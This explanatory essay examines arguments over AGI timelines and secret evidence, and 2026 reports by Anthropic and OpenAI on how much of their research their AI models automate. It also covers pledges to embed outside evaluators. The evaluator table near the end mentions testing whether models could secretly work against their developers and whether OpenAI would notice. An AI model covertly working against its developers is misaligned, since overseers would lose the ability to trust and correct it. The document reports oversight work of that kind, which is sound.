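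Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started its own large programme. The Japanese project missed most of its goals. In 1992 the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately admitted their colleagues may have exaggerated the threat to get government funding. Taylor saw a similar pattern in AI safety. People had told her that they had to build AGI before someone less careful did, and that they had to discuss their strategy in private.

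Taylor also thought that AI researchers punished their critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked the field's methods in 1965, his colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. When Gary Marcus repeated his doubts about then-current methods in 2018, prominent researchers agreed with much of what he said but complained that he offered no solution. Taylor objected that if critics have to propose a better route to AGI before anyone will listen, each of them gives people a new reason to expect it soon.

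One of the researchers Taylor quoted, Zachary Lipton, replied that she had taken his words slightly out of context. He said that he was more sceptical than Marcus, and that they had often argued because Marcus was too hopeful about AGI arriving fairly soon. Taylor apologised and added a note to her post. Lipton's hostile reply to Marcus was therefore poor evidence that researchers attack critics to protect short timelines.

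Taylor did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away. She thought most people who predicted it sooner were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. She allowed that some researchers might have private evidence that AGI was close, but considered this unlikely. She left the technical case against short timelines mostly to Marcus. She reported that a respected person in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all, in case they helped someone build AGI sooner.

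### Biased reasoning and fraud

Several readers disliked the word "scam". One objected to using it for "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning", which most people are guilty of at times. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows what it is. She was right that the damage is the same, but the distinction still matters to someone deciding what to believe, because a listener can ignore a liar's reasons but a biased person's may be good.

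The same reader pointed out that most of the people they knew who argued for short timelines worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities also gain from alarm, because they sell advice about new dangers. Others thought the pressure was to predict long timelines. One of them argued that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who remembered earlier collapses in funding and feared that hype would cause another, and listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as famous researchers who had said AGI was far away. Taylor had shown that some people gain from predicting AGI soon, but had not compared their influence with that of people who gain from caution.

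Later progress in AI counted against her. A commenter who had been sceptical in 2019 admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. The commenter thought that people promoting AI, whatever their motives, had been right that others underrated it. This does not show that the organisation's secret reasons were good, since a forecaster can be right about the direction of progress for bad reasons.

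### Why someone might keep reasons secret

Taylor's critics also argued that some reasons are dangerous to publish. Suppose a researcher expects AGI soon because she has noticed that two existing techniques would work well together. If she says so, someone may combine them. One commenter compared this to physicists debating in public whether an atomic bomb was possible. But if she keeps the idea secret, she may have no good rebuttal when a critic publishes a weak argument for long timelines, and readers who see no reply will think the critic has won.

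Even a hint that a secret exists can reveal information. A commenter gave the example of the US Space Shuttle, which did not make economic sense. The Soviet Union assumed it had a hidden purpose and built a copy to be ready when that purpose became clear.

But a listener can't easily tell whether an organisation has good secret reasons. Suppose 80 per cent of organisations with good reasons would say they had them, and 40 per cent of those without would say so too. Hearing the claim then doubles her odds that the organisation has good reasons. If both kinds are equally likely to make the claim, because it helps them raise money, hearing it doesn't change her odds.

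People also had a reason for secrecy that did not depend on any technical idea. During the 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy's funding, one person recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation on AI or were its senior advisers. As this person remembered it, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

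This is one person's memory of a confidential event and includes no names, so outsiders can't check it. If it is accurate, people who read the foundation's published forecasts two years later did not know that some of its advisers had been taking earlier dates seriously.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

By 2026 much of the private evidence about timelines was inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from the companies. METR's time horizons, for example, measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, but not how much of Anthropic's research the model does.

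In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses an automation scale developed by Epoch AI, which had divided the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5. Epoch AI called this a first attempt and asked for corrections. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the main levels:

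- At level 0, people do the work without AI.
- At level 3, AI "collaborates", which means that it does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI works with no human involved.

Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It put more than 90 per cent at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

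According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based these ratings on internal records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It used its own models to do the rating. To check the 26 per cent figure, an outsider would need to rate a sample of the same records, which are private. The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely someone directed the work. If staff gave some of their directions in person, a model reading Slack could rate closely directed work as if it had been done from a general instruction. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could produce the same index and have outsiders validate it.

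OpenAI chose a target instead of an index. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as an AI that can complete clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days.

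By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents but not how much it gains from them. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures are hard to interpret and that its computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

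OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of several days, so these results give only limited support to its claim.

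The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeeded at 50 of 100 tasks, clearly failed at 20 and had uncertain outcomes on 30, this method would give a success rate of 71 per cent, though the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

News reports can overstate claims based on private evidence. OpenAI wrote that several teams had seen fewer researchers come to their office hours for help with experiments, and that one team had stopped holding office hours. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding them.

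### Whether the companies' research is getting faster

Neither company's measure shows how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic's index, for example, is compatible with three different results. If its percentages describe shares of working time, and Claude does the 26 per cent it leads instantly while everything else takes as long as before, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made the next 64 per cent of the work 1.5 times as fast, research would be 1.9 times as fast. But if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, the gain could be close to nothing.

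OpenAI made a similar point about its own figures, saying that it does not expect overall progress to keep pace with the growth in agent use. As AI takes over more tasks, the ones hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and hold back the rest, and high-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce. OpenAI does say that many staff have the impression that agents are speeding up research meaningfully. Outsiders can't see the underlying tasks, so they can't tell how far the rising success rates OpenAI describes conflict with Naam's view that the company's internal figures show much slower progress.

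In May METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR criticised how Anthropic had summarised its evidence, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

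METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) accounted for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### How much weight insiders deserve

Insiders sometimes know things that forecasting skill cannot replace, such as how much OpenAI was already spending on training in 2022. Company leaders were also more accurate than superforecasters in Todd's comparison of AI forecasts. But company leaders have products and shares to sell, and Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers regarded their predictions of imminent AGI as marketing spin.

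A company's financial interest in reporting fast progress can make its admissions of slow progress more informative than its announcements of fast progress. Suppose a company would announce fast progress 90 per cent of the time if its progress were fast and 60 per cent of the time if it were slow, and would otherwise admit to slow progress. An announcement of fast progress multiplies a listener's odds that progress is fast by 1.5 (90/60). An admission of slow progress multiplies her odds that it is slow by 4, because the company would make one 40 per cent of the time if progress were slow and 10 per cent of the time if it were fast.

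By this reasoning, OpenAI's statement that its agents needed help with over half of the longer tasks they completed successfully deserves more weight than its announcement of an intern, and Anthropic's statement that none of its research is fully autonomous deserves more weight than its 26 per cent figure. But companies can also gain from modest claims. When people fear losing control of AI, a company may reassure customers and regulators by saying that humans still set its priorities.

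Anthropic published its index five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company said the public needed more information as the world considered a slowdown. A high figure could attract investors and support Amodei's case, so it is hard to correct for the company's interests by assuming they all favour the same answer.

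Outsiders have better reason to trust insiders about what their systems did last month than about when AGI will arrive. Insiders have records of what their systems did that nobody else has seen, but forecasting AGI also requires extrapolation, and colleagues with the same records can disagree.

### Sharing a conclusion without all the evidence

One reply to Taylor suggested that forecasters who can't publish all their evidence should publish their whole probability distribution and say how much of it depends on reasons they won't share. A forecaster might say that public evidence gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2035, and that her private evidence raises this to 40 per cent. Her odds have risen from 1:9 to 6:9, so she has multiplied them by 6 because of the private evidence. A listener who trusts her less might multiply them by only 2, which gives him odds of 2:9, or about 18 per cent. He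 could not make this correction if she had published only the 40 per cent figure.

She could also publish predictions about events in the next year or two without revealing her reasons. If her secret reasons are good, she should do better on some of these predictions than people who don't know them. Altman did something like this when he set a deadline for the research intern, but OpenAI decided what counted as an intern and whether it had built one. The prediction would have been a better test if an outside group had agreed on the tasks in advance and marked the results.

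In the 2025 argument about Open Philanthropy, one participant recalled that Anthropic had officially predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. The prediction has a clear date, but people could argue for years about whether it had come true.

People can show what they believe by betting on it, without explaining why they believe it. The same participant recalled that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Another participant said that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned unusually high returns by investing on the assumption that AI would progress faster than the markets expected. If so, they had a strong incentive to get their private forecasts right. But outsiders could have learned from those investments only if they had known about them at the time.

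Some evidence is too sensitive to publish but safe to show to a few people. A commenter on Taylor's post doubted that everyone could agree on a trusted judge, but thought that two people who distrust each other could often find a third whom both trust. In 2026 the AI companies promised to give such people access.

### What came of the pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host outside evaluators and give them access like its employees have. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators send in the bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their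 own evaluators.

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

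Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raised doubts about Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

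METR's arrangement is closer to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can object to redactions in public without revealing what was removed. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for assessing risks, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

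OpenAI took longer. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company said it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
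|---|---|---|
| METR | Behaviour that OpenAI did not intend, in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; the companies have yet to settle the scope of a second assessment |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
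| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the agreements but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed employees also thought OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. They know the company from inside, but their dispute with it also gives them a reason to criticize it.

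Access also can't remove the uncertainty about future models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. An evaluator who confirmed every figure in Anthropic's index would still have to guess how fast those figures will rise.

The OpenAI agreements won't test OpenAI's claim to have a research intern, because they cover whether its models behave safely and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. METR is better placed to check Anthropic's 26 per cent, and Anthropic has said it wants outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. If METR's access includes the work records behind the index, its staff could rate a sample themselves and compare their ratings with Claude's. They would find it harder to measure how much that work speeds up progress,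 partly because some progress comes from better architecture, which Anthropic says it will generally try to share only when the stakes justify it.
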